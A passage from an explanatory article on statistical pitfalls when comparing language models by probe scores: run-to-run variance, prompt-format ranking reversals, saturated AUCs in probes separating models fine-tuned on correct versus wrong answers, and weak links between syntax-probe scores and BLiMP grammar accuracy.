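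When one recipe has several runs and the other only one, Sellam and colleagues recommend computing an interval for the first, reporting where the single network falls, and drawing only cautious conclusions, because the other recipe's variation is unknown. Suppose the researcher has all five runs of A and one network of B that scores 0.54. The 95% confidence interval for A's average is 0.57 to 0.63, so A's recipe does better on average than this particular network. But the expected range for a single new run of A is 0.53 to 0.67, which includes B's score, so B's recipe may be no worse than A's.

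### Rankings that reverse between prompt settings

The prompt can change which model scores higher. Li and Ni found that Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 percentage points on school science questions, but led by 16.6 points when they added two solved examples to the prompt. These figures are answer accuracies, not probe scores, but the prompt could affect probe scores too because it also changes the activations a probe reads.

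The reversal came mostly from Llama-3.2-3B, whose accuracy dropped from 0.885 to 0.677 when Li and Ni added the two examples. The same model was involved in 15 of the 16 reversals they found across four benchmarks. The format of the examples caused most of the drop. With the answer options in their original order, accuracy was 0.67 when the examples were inside the question and 0.89 when they were given as earlier turns of a conversation. A researcher who had tested only the first format might have mistaken a formatting problem for a lack of knowledge.

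Li and Ni therefore compare models separately in each setting.

1. Within a setting, give both models the same 16 prompts, which combine four wordings with four orders of the answer options.
2. For each question, average the difference between the two models over these prompts.
3. Compute the average difference over all questions and its standard error.
4. Build an interval with a larger multiplier than the usual 1.96, so that all intervals on the benchmark are likely to hold at once. For 105 pairs of models in two settings, the multiplier was 3.51.
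5. Name a winner only if the intervals in all settings exclude zero and agree on which model is ahead.

Of 270 pairs across the four benchmarks, 221 had a winner by this rule, 16 were reversals and 33 remained undecided. The rule is less sensitive than averaging the settings. In simulations where one model really was better in both settings, the rule identified the better model in 89.5% of cases, while averaging did so in nearly all.

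The comparison also requires scoring both models on the same prompts. Li and Ni compared each model with itself, scoring it once on each half of the prompts. Their rule produced a false winner in 3.6% of these comparisons, and averaging the settings produced one in 18.7%.

The researcher can follow the same steps with probe results in place of answers. For example, one setting might present a statement alone, and another might ask a chat model whether the statement is true. For a claim about training recipes, the intervals must also include the variation between training runs.

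### Scores too close to the maximum

A probe can't rank models if they all score near the maximum. Zolfaghari took five language models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters and fine-tuned two versions of each, one on correct answers and one on plausible but wrong answers. Zolfaghari then used linear probes to distinguish the activations of the two versions. The table also gives the AUC of the same kind of probe before fine-tuning.

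| Model | AUC before | AUC after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B (three runs) | 0.72–0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25–0.28 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.73 | 0.9997 | 0.27 |

Every final score is practically 1, so the gain in the last column is about 1 minus the starting score. The two smallest models gained the most because they started lowest, and the column doesn't show whether fine-tuning had more effect on some models than on others.

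A probe can also score near-perfectly by detecting a difference other than the one being studied. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each model on random subsets of data unrelated to the honest/dishonest distinction. Probes told the two versions apart with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe separated three kinds of reasoning with 100% balanced accuracy (permutation test, p < 0.0002), but differences in task format explained the separation entirely.

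Harder test items can reveal differences between models, but they can also push every score close to chance. When Zolfaghari tested the probes on reworded questions, the AUCs fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. With only 106 questions per type of rewording, the standard error of an AUC is at least about 0.04, so we can't rank the five models from these scores either. Zolfaghari also cautions that the fine-tuning settings in this test may have differed from those in the main experiment. Testing on questions from another benchmark did separate one model from the rest, with Pythia-1.4B dropping to 0.91 while the others stayed above 0.99.

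Log-loss can keep changing after AUC has reached its maximum, because it penalises low-confidence predictions even when the probe ranks every item correctly. When Zolfaghari removed from the activations the direction that separated the two control versions, the log-loss of the main probes rose by 4% to 23%, although most of them had an AUC of 1. Two other measures that can still vary are the distance of the items from the decision boundary and the AUC after training on only a few examples. All three depend on the regularisation penalty and the width of the representation, so they require closely matched probes.

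### A higher probe score need not mean better behaviour

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models with higher syntax-probe scores also handle grammar better. Their probes predicted which words in a sentence are grammatically linked, and the score was the share of links they recovered. The researchers measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and a model succeeds if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical one.

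Across the 32 models, none of the three types of syntax probe significantly predicted overall BLiMP accuracy. For the best-known type, the structural probe, a score ten percentage points higher was associated with accuracy 1.3 points higher (p = 0.117). This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.08 to 0.57, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate correlation. Because many of the models belong to the same families, they also provide less evidence than 32 independent models would.

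When Agarwal and colleagues analysed 13 grammatical phenomena separately, they found a significant relation for only one, the agreement of words like "herself" with the noun they refer to. They doubt that even this result reflects syntax. A control probe that had learned only how similar words are in meaning also predicted accuracy on one phenomenon, irregular word forms, which should not depend on word meaning.

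Results for individual sentences, which don't depend on the number of models, support the same conclusion. For four difficult sets, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe found the one link that matters for the correct choice. In three of them, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40% to 60% of sentences. Unrelated results would match about as often. For example, if a probe is right 60% of the time and a model 70%, they would match on 54% of sentences by chance.

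If A has a higher syntax-probe score than B, a linear probe can recover more of the grammatical links from A's activations. A researcher who wants to know which model uses grammar better should test that directly.
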